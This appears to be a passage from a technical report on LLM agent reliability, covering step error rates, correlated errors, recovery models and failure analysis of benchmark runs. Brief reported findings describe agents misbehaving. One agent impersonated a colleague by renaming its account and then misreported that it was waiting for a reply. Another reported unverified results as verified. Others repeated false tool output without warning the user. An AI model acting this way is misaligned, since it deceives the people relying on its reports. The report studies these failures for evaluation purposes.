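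Differences in error rate between steps matter a great deal for predicting results on longer tasks, but hardly at all if the tester only wants the result for the task they measured. Suppose an agent's error rate is 0.5% on the first call and rises by half a percentage point with each call. It gets all of its first eight calls right 83% of the time, as it would with a constant error rate of about 2.3%. At that constant rate, it would get 20 calls in a row right 63% of the time, but with the rising rate the figure is 34%.

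Measuring the error rate of late steps directly takes many runs, because only runs with no earlier errors can be used to estimate it. With 200 runs and a 5% error rate at every step, about 75 runs reach step 20 without an error.

### Correlated errors

If an agent tends to make its mistakes in the same runs, does that help or hurt? Take two steps that each go wrong with probability *e*. Then

P(both right) = (1 − *e*)² + *c*,

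where *c* is the covariance of the two errors. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce, zero if they are independent, and negative if one makes the other less likely. Positive correlation therefore raises the chance of a perfect run, as long as the two error rates stay the same.

An example of 1,000 runs with a 10% error rate at each step shows why. Every row of the table has 200 errors, and only their distribution differs.

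| How the errors fall | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same run | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Independently | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 855 | 90 | 55 |
| Always in the same run | 900 | 0 | 100 |

When errors bunch together, they use up fewer runs.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, derive the opposite. In an appendix, they suppose that each of *T* steps fails with probability *e* and that any two errors have the same positive covariance *c*. They show, correctly, that the number of errors then varies more from run to run. From this they conclude that the chance of a perfect run is at most

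exp(−*eT* − *cT*(*T* − 1)/2),

which would make correlated errors worse than independent ones. This step doesn't follow. If the average number of errors stays the same and the variation grows, there are more runs with many errors but usually also more with none. Two steps are enough to refute the bound. With *e* = 0.1 and errors that always coincide, *c* is 0.09, and the formula allows at most 75% perfect runs. The true figure is 90%. In the main text, Khanal and colleagues also give a lower limit for the probability of failure that grows exponentially with the number of steps, although no probability can exceed 1.

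Their intuition that a confused agent tends to stay confused is plausible. Confusion adds errors to runs that already have one, which lowers any score that gives partial credit and makes recovery less likely. It can't reduce the number of perfect runs, because a perfect run never contains the mistake that starts the confusion.

Their own results also don't show success falling faster than independent errors would predict. One of their models, DeepSeek V3, completed 92.9% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 79.8% of those that take two hours or more. The long tasks take at least 24 times as long, so if errors were independent and an agent's steps grew in proportion to human time, it would complete at most about 17% of them (0.929²⁴). Human time is a poor measure of an agent's steps, and averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the decline look gentler. The comparison therefore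 can't establish how errors correlate, but it does show that the decline needs no special explanation.

With three or more steps, correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to tell whether multiplying the steps' success rates overestimates or underestimates the share of perfect runs. Suppose three steps each have an error rate of 10%, and errors occur either alone or in all three steps at once. Each pair of steps can then have slightly positively correlated errors while 72.4% of runs are perfect, compared with 72.9% if errors were independent. The answer depends on whether success on all earlier steps makes the next step more likely to succeed. Lin and colleagues prove that when this holds at every step, the product of the steps' overall success rates is too low, for any number of steps.

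The most familiar source of such correlation is that some requests are harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on nine out of ten requests and 81% on the rest. Its average is about 98%, which suggests it will complete 67% of 20-step tasks. It actually completes 88%, nearly all of them easy requests. This higher rate should not reassure the company, because customers with hard requests almost never get a correct result.

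### Adding recovery

An agent can recover from an error. For example, it can open the wrong booking, notice that the date is wrong, and open the right one. The calculation so far has assumed that a single error ruins the run, but a model with three states allows for recovery.

- Clean: everything the agent has done and concluded is right.
- Contaminated: there is a mistake in the record, but the agent can still put it right. It has taken booking B for the customer's flight, say, and not yet cancelled anything.
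- Failed: the agent has done something that it cannot undo, such as cancelling booking B.

At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *a* or fails outright with probability *d*. A contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails with probability *f*, and otherwise stays as it is. If *C*ₜ and *X*ₜ are the shares of clean and contaminated runs after *t* steps,

*C*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a* − *d*)*C*ₜ + *rX*ₜ

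*X*ₜ₊₁ = *aC*ₜ + (1 − *r* − *f*)*X*ₜ.

All runs start clean. A run that is still contaminated when it ends counts as unsuccessful, because the agent never corrected the mistake.

In this example, the total error rate is still 2% per step, with *a* = 1.5% and *d* = 0.5%, and a contaminated run fails with probability *f* = 10% at each further step.

| | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
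| 8 steps, no recovery | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| 8 steps, *r* = 30% | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| 20 steps, no recovery | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 20 steps, *r* = 30% | 82% | 3% | 15% |

Without recovery, the clean share is just 0.98ᴺ again. With recovery, the benefit grows with length. A contaminated run eventually fails with probability *f*/(*r* + *f*), here a quarter, so over a long run the agent loses clean runs at a rate of about

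*d* + *a* × *f*/(*r* + *f*) = 0.5% + 1.5% × 0.25 ≈ 0.9%

per step instead of 2%. Doubling the recovery rate to 60% raises the 20-step figure only from 82% to 85%. Even perfect, instant recovery would leave it at 0.995²⁰, or 90%, because nothing in the model rescues a run from an outright failure. For an agent that moves money, reducing *d* is therefore worth more than the same reduction in *a*.

These transition rates are invented, and estimates from real agents are scarce. A simulated household test by Lin and colleagues suggests that the model overestimates how much recovery helps. After a first error, agents got their plan back to where it had been in about six runs out of ten, but at most one run in ten then succeeded, because undoing the damage had used up the allowed steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed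 runs by teams of agents and found none in which a response removed the wrong state. That sample contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate *r*.

### Predicted and observed success on chains of 20 subtasks

APIFlow-Bench allows a direct test of the multiplication. In its tasks, an agent works with software interfaces and doesn't talk to a customer. One task, for example, is to fix a nightly data download that fails because an access token has expired. Each of the benchmark's invented systems, which Wan and colleagues call worlds, has a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. An agent attempts each subtask separately, and also attempts chains that run from the first subtask up to a given one.

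The 19 models passed 93% of single subtasks. Wan and colleagues multiplied the single-subtask success rates separately for each model and world, which predicted an average success rate of 41.4% for chains of 20. The models passed 74.4% of those chains. For chains of two, the predicted average of 84.4% almost matched the actual 84.3%, although large differences in individual worlds cancelled out.

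The grading is a simpler explanation for the 33-percentage-point gap than errors bunching together, though a gap that large looks like strong evidence of bunching. To produce the gap on its own, bunching would have to cut the average error rate after a clean start from about 4.3% per subtask to 1.5%.

A chain's grade depends on the last subtask and any earlier results that later subtasks need. The agent doesn't have to repeat the other results, and the subtasks deliberately have few links between them. In the chains of 20 that passed, the median run made only 14 tool calls, so it can hardly have carried out 20 separate subtasks. The predicted 41.4% corresponds to a success rate of about 95.7% per subtask. If only seven subtasks affected the grade, independent errors would give 0.957⁷, or about 73%, almost exactly the observed figure. Seven is plausible because many subtasks need at least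 two calls. If 14 counted, the prediction would be 54%, and selective grading would explain only about 13 points of the 33-point gap. Wan and colleagues don't report how many subtasks counted in each chain, so selective grading could account for anything from part of the gap to all of it.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison uses only nine worlds, and results vary enormously between them. Treating each world as one task gives a margin of error of roughly 24 points around the 74.4%. Chance is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole gap, but it could have produced much of it. Wan and colleagues also exclude two worlds in which no model passed the chain of 20. Their reason is sensible, since the graders there check steps that the instructions don't mention, but excluding worlds after seeing every model fail raises the observed rate. It is 60.9% with those two worlds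 included. If the prediction for them were also about 41%, the gap would shrink to about 20 points.

Failures in delivering the final answer can't explain why the models beat the prediction, because those failures lowered the observed result. In 169 of the 219 failed runs, the agent left the system in the correct state and then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. Had the grader ignored the answers, 94% of the runs would have passed. These failures still fit poorly with the multiplication, which spreads the risk over all the steps, because 167 of them occurred in just two worlds. The published counts imply that in the other seven worlds, the models passed about 92% of chains of 20, much the same as for a single subtask. This evidence suggests that long tasks are risky mainly because they are more likely to include something the agent can't do.

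So APIFlow-Bench is weak evidence about correlation, but it is good evidence that a company can't predict success on long tasks with the common shortcut of testing short ones separately and multiplying the results.

### Correlation measured within runs

Lin and colleagues avoid selective grading by marking every step of the same runs. In one experiment, a model answered sets of four unrelated questions, either in a single conversation or in separate ones. Each of the experiment's four conditions had 150 sets.

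| Questions | Conversation | Correlation between errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Shared | 0.089 | 0.023 to 0.159 |
| School mathematics | Separate | 0.000 | −0.072 to 0.086 |
| Trivia | Shared | 0.001 | −0.069 to 0.086 |
| Trivia | Separate | 0.019 | −0.056 to 0.095 |

In the shared mathematics conversations, multiplying the overall success rates predicts that 37% of sets would be perfect, and the model achieved 42%. The two-step identity predicts a difference in this direction. But this was the only positive result of four, and its interval barely excludes zero. The questions were also unrelated, which removed most of the ways one error could lead to another.

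The household test, in which agents find and move objects in a simulated home, is closer to real work because every action changes what the agent sees next. A planning program can calculate the shortest remaining route to the goal, and Lin and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it made that route longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the overall success rates predicts that 49.0% of runs will contain no wrong step in the first 20, but 62.2% actually did. Over the first 50 steps, the predicted share was 13.9% and the observed share was 27.4%.

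The correlation behind this gap is small. Between a clean record and a correct next step, it was 0.079 across all runs, and 0.035 when Lin and colleagues compared only repeated attempts at the same game. Much of it therefore comes from some games being harder than others. A small correlation can have a large effect late in a run because of the identity

*q* − *p* = ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √((1 − *R*)/*R*),

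where *p* is the step's overall success rate, *q* its success rate after a clean record, ρ the correlation, and *R* the share of runs that are still clean. With *p* = 96.5%, ρ = 0.079 and 60% of runs still clean, the error rate in the clean runs is about 2.3% instead of 3.5%. As *R* falls, the difference grows.

The estimates also depend on what counts as a wrong step. When Lin and colleagues counted an action as correct only if it brought the goal closer, the correlation within games rose from 0.035 to 0.395. With a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the interval included zero under the lenient definition, and the correlation was about 0.27 under two stricter ones. These results are consistent enough in sign to justify treating a product of overall success rates as pessimistic, but they don't provide a correction factor for a refund agent.

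### Errors after a model's own errors

Errors can become correlated when a model imitates its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or background knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one of these words, looks up the number and adds that number to a running total.

All but the two smallest models in the first experiment got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn wrong. Per-turn accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

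Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with wrong answers. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with a completely correct history, so length caused some of the decline. The more errors they put into the history, the lower accuracy fell.

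Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but were no better at handling earlier errors. Three very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Telling models to check their own answers helped only partly. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation reduced the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

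That is encouraging, because many of today's agents use reasoning models. But a customer-service agent has to rely on the results of earlier calls, so a booking it misread at call 2 can still spoil the cancellation at call 7, even if the model has no tendency to imitate its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also report signs of the imitation effect in more realistic agent tests, but the result for reasoning models comes from the sums.

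Imitation of earlier errors begins only after the first error, so it adds errors to runs that already contain one and leaves the number of perfect runs unchanged. Average accuracy over all turns includes the effect of those extra errors, so raising it to the power *N* underestimates the number of perfect runs. The loss of accuracy in a long conversation does reduce that number, because it occurs even when there are no earlier errors.

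### The same steps in a longer task

There is another reason why a step error rate from a short task may not apply to a long one. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave models a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. One version had 24 steps, and another had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. If accuracy depended only on the steps themselves, a model would get the first 24 right equally often in both versions.

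The models were less likely to get the same early steps right when the task was longer. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version and 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one. Three further experiments, each with new problems, also found a drop. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and versions of 48 and 96 steps, success on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task. Some of those runs gave no readable answer, but the drop would have been at least 22.8 points even if all the unreadable runs had been right.

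Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the extra numbers added only 144 tokens. When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate returned to the level of the short version.

The two models were small and solved arithmetic puzzles, without tools or customers. The effect is also the opposite of the one in APIFlow-Bench, where long chains succeeded more often than the results on single subtasks predicted. So testers can't assume that multiplying success rates always underestimates how often a whole chain succeeds.

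### Is the failure rate constant?

A constant step error rate would make reliability very easy to summarise. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that something like it holds for tasks measured by the time a person needs for them. The data came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on programming and research tasks lasting from seconds to hours. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length, like the remaining quantity of a radioactive substance:

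*S*(*t*) = ½^(*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

If the failure rate is constant, as Ord hypothesized, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% length is four to six times shorter than the 50% length across models, compared with about three times shorter under a constant rate. This suggests that the success rate falls faster than Ord's curve on short tasks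 and more slowly on long ones.

Later analyses found the same pattern, and Ord changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as writing in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rate declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that has completed the first half of a task without failing would be less likely to fail in the second half than it was in the first.

Zhao shows that the data can't support that conclusion either. Each task in the METR collection has only one length, so a curve of success against length reflects both changes in the failure rate during a task and differences between tasks. Suppose that, at each length, half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of four hours. The agent would complete 55% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, 55% at one hour would imply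 only 9% at four hours. The failure rate therefore seems to decline during a task, although it is constant in every one. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves the stronger result that curves of the kind METR fits are compatible even with a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, an agent that succeeds on a task with probability *p* would succeed with probability *p*² on one twice as long and equally hard per minute. Its success rate on tasks of double length should therefore equal its pass^2 (the chance of succeeding in both of two runs) on tasks of the original length. A lower success rate means the failure rate is rising. For the leading models in METR's two data releases, pass^2 typically matched the success rate on tasks only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.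 They therefore did worse at double length than they would with a constant failure rate, which points to a rising one.

This result is fragile. In the newer release, none of the ten leading models shows a clear rise when Zhao uses only tasks that people had been timed on. The argument also assumes that the early steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, which the arithmetic experiment shows can be false. For now, it is reasonable to treat a constant rate as a convenient rough summary of a set of tasks, and to treat whether the rate rises or falls during a single task as an open question.

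A company can check whether its agent's error rate on short tasks also applies to longer ones by building requests of different lengths that begin in the same way. For example, one customer asks to cancel a Denver flight, and another with identical bookings asks to cancel the Denver flight and then move a Boston one. The tester records whether each run is still correct once the agent has handled the Denver flight. If the cancellation goes wrong more often when a second request is waiting, the short task's error rate doesn't apply to the long task, and the company has to test the long one directly.

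## Finding where errors enter and which tool calls decide the outcome

Step error rates show which call an agent tends to get wrong first, but not why it made the mistake or whether that mistake caused the run to fail. To find that out, somebody has to read failed runs from beginning to end.

### How to read a failed run

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read failed runs in two passes. They first marked every error, including those the agent later corrected. Then they looked for the earliest error the agent never recovered from and treated it as the cause of the failure. The second pass matters because the most obvious mistake in a run often results from an earlier, less obvious one.

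In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) also propose judging each step by what the agent could have known at the time. The procedure below combines these ideas with a search for evidence the agent overlooked.

1. Make sure that the agent really failed. The answer key may be wrong, or the software around the agent may have broken down.
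2. Mark every wrong step, judging each by the information available at that point.
3. Find the earliest wrong belief or choice that the agent never corrected.
4. Follow it forward to the write action it caused, noting each call or message that relied on it.
5. Search everything before that write action for evidence against it. Record whether the agent acted on the evidence, mentioned it and carried on, or ignored it.

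Step 1 can remove many runs. Wang and colleagues, whose study of failed multi-agent runs came up in the previous section, searched the logs of a public collection of 58 failures. In 25 of them, a model provider's content filter had stopped the run, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

### A failed Denver cancellation

Suppose the customer wants to cancel the Denver flight on 12 June, which is booking A, and the run goes like this.

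| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer | Three bookings: A, B and C |
| 2 | Opens booking B | Denver, 26 June, basic fare, $180, three weeks old |
| 3 | Writes in its reasoning that B is the flight to cancel | None |
| 4 | Opens booking A to look for a payment card | Denver, 12 June, standard fare, $420 |
| 5 | Works out the refund as $180 − $60 | $120 |
| 6 | Cancels booking B | Cancelled |
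| 7 | Refunds $120 | Refund issued |

Steps 3, 5, 6 and 7 are wrong. At step 3, the agent chose booking B after opening only one of the three bookings. At step 5, it deducted the fee for standard fares, although B is a basic fare that the customer could no longer cancel. It then cancelled the booking without asking for confirmation and paid a refund that the policy didn't allow.

The earliest uncorrected error is the agent's belief at step 3, which caused the cancellation at step 6, a write action. By then, the result of step 2 had shown that the policy ruled out cancelling B, and the result of step 4 had shown a second Denver flight, but the agent mentioned neither warning.

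The errors at steps 3 and 5 need different remedies. If the agent had asked which flight the customer meant, the run could have succeeded. If it had checked the fare rule without asking about the flight, it would have told the customer that the ticket couldn't be cancelled. The run would still have failed, but the customer would have kept the seat. A tester should record both the error that started the failure and the last check that could have prevented the harm.

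When an agent's reasoning is hidden, the wrong belief first becomes visible at step 5, where the agent uses booking B's price. The tester can then record only that the error entered between steps 2 and 5.

### What people found in 39 failed shop runs

Barke and colleagues ran GPT-4o once on each of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and read the 39 runs that failed. The table shows their percentages as numbers of runs, with an example of each cause of failure from the Denver case.

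| Cause of the failure | Runs | What it could look like in the Denver case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked information about what the customer wanted | 13 | The customer never says which Denver flight |
| It broke an instruction or departed from its plan | 8 | It cancels without waiting for a yes |
| It misread a tool result | 8 | It takes booking B's price for booking A's |
| It misunderstood the request | 6 | It changes the flight instead of cancelling it |
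| No tool could do what the customer asked | 2 | The customer wants the refund in cash |
| It invented or left out information | 1 | It makes up a waiver of the fee |
| The system failed | 1 | The booking database doesn't respond |

None of the 39 failures came from an invalid tool call, such as one with a missing argument. The software rejects such calls with an error message, so an agent can usually correct them. Most of the decisive errors broke no rule that the software checks.

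Some of the 13 failures in the top row may come from flaws in the test, because Cuadron and colleagues judged the customer's instructions too vague in 53 of the same 115 tasks. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the shares may not hold for current agents.

Reading each run took about 20 minutes, or 13 hours for all 39. On 30 runs from three collections, agreement between pairs of readers averaged 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

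Language models are much less dependable at finding the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues had people mark it in runs by coding and computer-use agents, then asked six leading models to find it. The highest success rates were 26.8% on the coding runs and 32.3% on the computer-use runs. A company can use a model to suggest where to look, but people should still read at least a sample of the runs.

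### Do write actions decide the outcome?

Reading every run is slow, so it would help to know in advance which tool calls matter most. Cuadron and colleagues tried to find out with a regression on τ-bench runs. Differences in the number of write actions predicted failure far better than differences in the number of reads, even though writes made up only 14% to 18% of steps in the runs they report.

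For each run, they counted the write actions and the reads and compared both counts with those of a successful reference run. Let *d*_w be the difference in the number of writes, ignoring its sign, and *d*_r the same for reads. Logistic regression then fits

ln(odds of success) = β₀ + β_w *d*_w + β_r *d*_r.

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio is the factor by which a change multiplies those odds. The odds ratio for one extra or missing write is *e* raised to the power β_w. It was 0.13 for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, which is an 87% drop in the odds. Odds of 4 would fall to 0.52, taking the success rate from 80% to 34%.

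| Model and domain | Odds ratio, one write | 80% success becomes | Odds ratio, one read | 80% success becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 0.35 | 58% | 0.99 | 80% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 34% | 0.96 | 79% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, shop | 0.45 | 64% | 0.98 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 26% | 0.89 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shop | 0.08 | 24% | 0.91 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 14% | 0.81 | 76% |

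One extra or missing write call cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, and one extra or missing read call cut them by 1% to 19%. (The paper's abstract swaps the airline and shop figures.) The small effects of reads can add up. At the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, five extra or missing reads would cut the odds by 65%, as much as one extra or missing write did for GPT-5 on shop tasks.

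Cuadron and colleagues conclude that failures stem mainly from errors in write actions. The regression only weakly supports this, because τ-bench grades a run by comparing databases. A missing write will almost always make the databases differ, while a read can't change them, so much of the contrast between reads and writes comes from the grading method. The odds ratios for writes may stay above zero partly because the formula counts calls rather than changes. If the software rejects a booking and the agent corrects it, the agent has made an extra write call but no extra change.

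The counts also miss the most important kind of wrong write. The failed Denver run and a good run each contain two writes, a cancellation and a refund, so the write difference is zero even though the agent cancelled the wrong flight. The failed run made four reads instead of six, so its read difference is two. In the regression, this run would look like a failure with errors only in its reads.

Counting reads is just as crude. An agent that opens booking A twice and never opens booking B has made the right number of reads but missed one it needed. Another agent may repeat a harmless lookup, which also changes the count. Counting useful and useless reads together tends to understate the effect of a missed read.

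Even with perfect counts, a regression that holds the writes fixed hides the harm a missed read does by causing a wrong write. In this invented example, the agent skips a necessary lookup in 100 of 1,000 runs, and every run with a stray write fails.

| | Runs | With a stray write | Without a stray write | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes the lookup | 900 | 50 | 850 | 765 | 85% |
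| Agent skips the lookup | 100 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 36% |

Skipping the lookup lowers the success rate from 85% to 36%. But among runs without a stray write, the success rate is 90% whether or not the agent did the lookup, and among runs with one it is zero either way. In a regression that includes stray writes, the lookup would therefore appear to have no effect.

Even without the regression, it makes sense to put checks before write actions, because only writes can damage the company's records and only about one step in six is a write. But the regression can't establish where the error began. A check before the cancellation has to include the question that the agent skipped earlier, or it will approve a well-formed request to cancel the wrong flight.

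Rerunning the agent from different points is more direct. In a test with a mock database, the tester can restore the database and the conversation to any step and let the agent continue from there, say 20 times. Suppose 16 of 20 continuations succeed from just before step 3 of the failed Denver run, but only one of 20 succeeds from just after it. Then the belief at step 3 decided the outcome, although it involved no tool call. If success instead stays high until just before step 6, the agent could still have saved the run after step 3, and the cancellation at step 6 decided the outcome.

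### Evidence that the agents didn't use

In the failed Denver run, the agent ignored warnings. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their 95 failed runs, in which teams of agents answered questions and wrote programs. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. In 88% of the 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Usually the agents never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and continued as before. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had found as verified.

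A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and nobody has yet compared a sample of it with human annotation that followed the same instructions. The exact percentages may be inaccurate, since models did badly at finding first mistakes in the study by Rahman and colleagues. People had already marked the step they considered decisive in the 88 runs, which allows a partial check. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of the runs. When the two differed, Claude's was usually earlier, which makes sense because it was looking for the origin of the error rather than the decisive step.

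The 88% also doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. Suppose agents make an error in each of 100 runs, and in 90 of them notice contrary evidence and correct the error. A study of the remaining ten runs would find that agents ignored the evidence every time. The 72% is more useful to a tester because it suggests that a checker using only the record could, in principle, have caught most of these failures.

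These were also not customer-service tasks. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides little evidence about wrong refunds or cancellations. Wang and colleagues describe a separate run that comes closer. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and never changed the name back. It sent the question to somebody else, then reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

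### How often agents recover

Two recent studies report different recovery rates because they define recovery differently. Rahman and colleagues count a run as a recovery if the agent makes a mistake but still completes the task, which happened in 30.5% of runs. In another 38.5% of runs, the agent never noticed its first mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of individual errors that agents resolved without help, which was 52% (725 of 1,403). Agents took a median of two steps to resolve an error on desktop tasks and three on websites.

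Resolving one error often isn't enough. Duan and colleagues report how many runs with errors completed their tasks.

| Errors the agent resolved | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Runs with partial recovery (the middle row) appear to do no better than runs with none, but they may have involved harder tasks, since a run must contain at least two errors to count as partial recovery and only one to count as no recovery. The 60% in the top row is lower than one might expect, perhaps because an agent can resolve an error and still run out of time, or because the annotators missed another error.

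Agents that recover from one error seem more likely to recover from similar ones. After resolving an error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned, but an equally good explanation is that some types of error are always easy to fix.

These rates are worse than in the previous section's example of the three-state model, where three-quarters of contaminated runs would eventually recover. They also come from tasks where the agent can often undo an error, such as by clicking on the right field after typing in the wrong one. A customer-service agent has to recover before the write action, and in the failed Denver run, only three steps separated the wrong belief from the cancellation.

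Feedback from the software may matter more than whether the agent notices a problem itself. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because failing tests and other feedback exposed the mistakes. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but lacked such feedback and stayed stuck. If a customer-service agent cancels the wrong booking and the system returns "Cancelled", that response doesn't reveal the mistake.

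### Error messages and plausible wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested the effect of feedback by introducing one fault into each run. Six models worked on 24 tasks in areas such as travel booking, messaging and share trading. In some runs, the software returned an error message reporting a timeout, an unavailable tool or a rejected parameter. In others, the call appeared to succeed but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

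Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where the call had worked. If they would have raised the same false alarms in the faulty runs, the wrong value itself alerted them in only about 44% of cases:

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44.

The same correction gives about 88% for error messages. A language model decided whether each agent had reacted, and it could only count reactions that the agent put into words. Missing the unspoken reactions could lower all the figures, but it can't easily explain such a large gap.

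The refund calculation in the Denver case shows why a wrong value is harder to handle than an error message. The tool should return $360. If it returns "service unavailable", the fault is immediately clear and the agent has no number to put into the refund call, so it has to retry, find another way, or stop. If the tool returns $260, the agent can carry on with the wrong number. To notice the fault, it has to subtract $60 from $420 itself, compare the results, and trust its own figure enough to question the tool. Otherwise, the mistake may go unnoticed until the customer checks a bank statement.

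Kraishan's results fit this explanation. The three kinds of error message called for different responses, but agents noticed all three at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%. Models with extended reasoning noticed faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary versions and changed their next action more often, but recovered about as often.

Kraishan notes that a wrong value can change what the agent reports without changing what it does to the system. Wrong values can therefore be dangerous even though runs with them ended in the expected state 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% agreement between two runs without any fault. In a refund task, the agent would copy the wrong number into a write action, and the effect on the records would be much larger.

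*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in tasks where agents had to work around the fault. The study tested nine models with error messages and wrong values that occurred either once or on every tool call. It also tested a prompt that warned of tool failures and explained how to respond. The table gives task success for two of the models.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Error message, once | Error message, every time | Wrong value, once | Wrong value, every time |
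|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76% | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

Under the ordinary prompt, a single wrong value from a tool made nearly all runs fail, although calling the tool again would have returned the correct value. Even with the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for wrong values than for error messages.

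The warning helped much more here than a similar instruction did for Kraishan, who told two versions of one Claude model to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. Their detection rate for wrong values hardly changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The wording may explain the difference, since Zhu and colleagues told the agents what kinds of failure to expect and what to do about them. The models or tasks could also explain it.

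### Why agents pass on results they doubt

Agents sometimes notice that a result is wrong and use it anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools and measured how often 14 models repeated the false content in their final answers. The models repeated false content from web searches in 68.0% of cases, from another agent's summaries in 40.1%, and from an arithmetic program in 35.5%.

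The arithmetic task is the closest to a refund calculation. Models could solve 85.3% of the problems without a tool, yet when the program returned a wrong number, they abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time. Two Qwen models wrote out their reasoning in full. In the arithmetic runs where they repeated the wrong number, they had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%, so noticing the error was not their main difficulty.

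Across the search and arithmetic tasks, the agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content. One model gave most of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. Repeating false content without a warning is close to a confident wrong action as this report uses the term, because the agent has a reason for doubt that neither its answer nor its behaviour reflects.

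The source of the number seems to matter too. Six of the models repeated wrong arithmetic in 40.2% of cases when it came from the tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied it. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model could call tools, so greater trust in the tool may not explain the whole gap.

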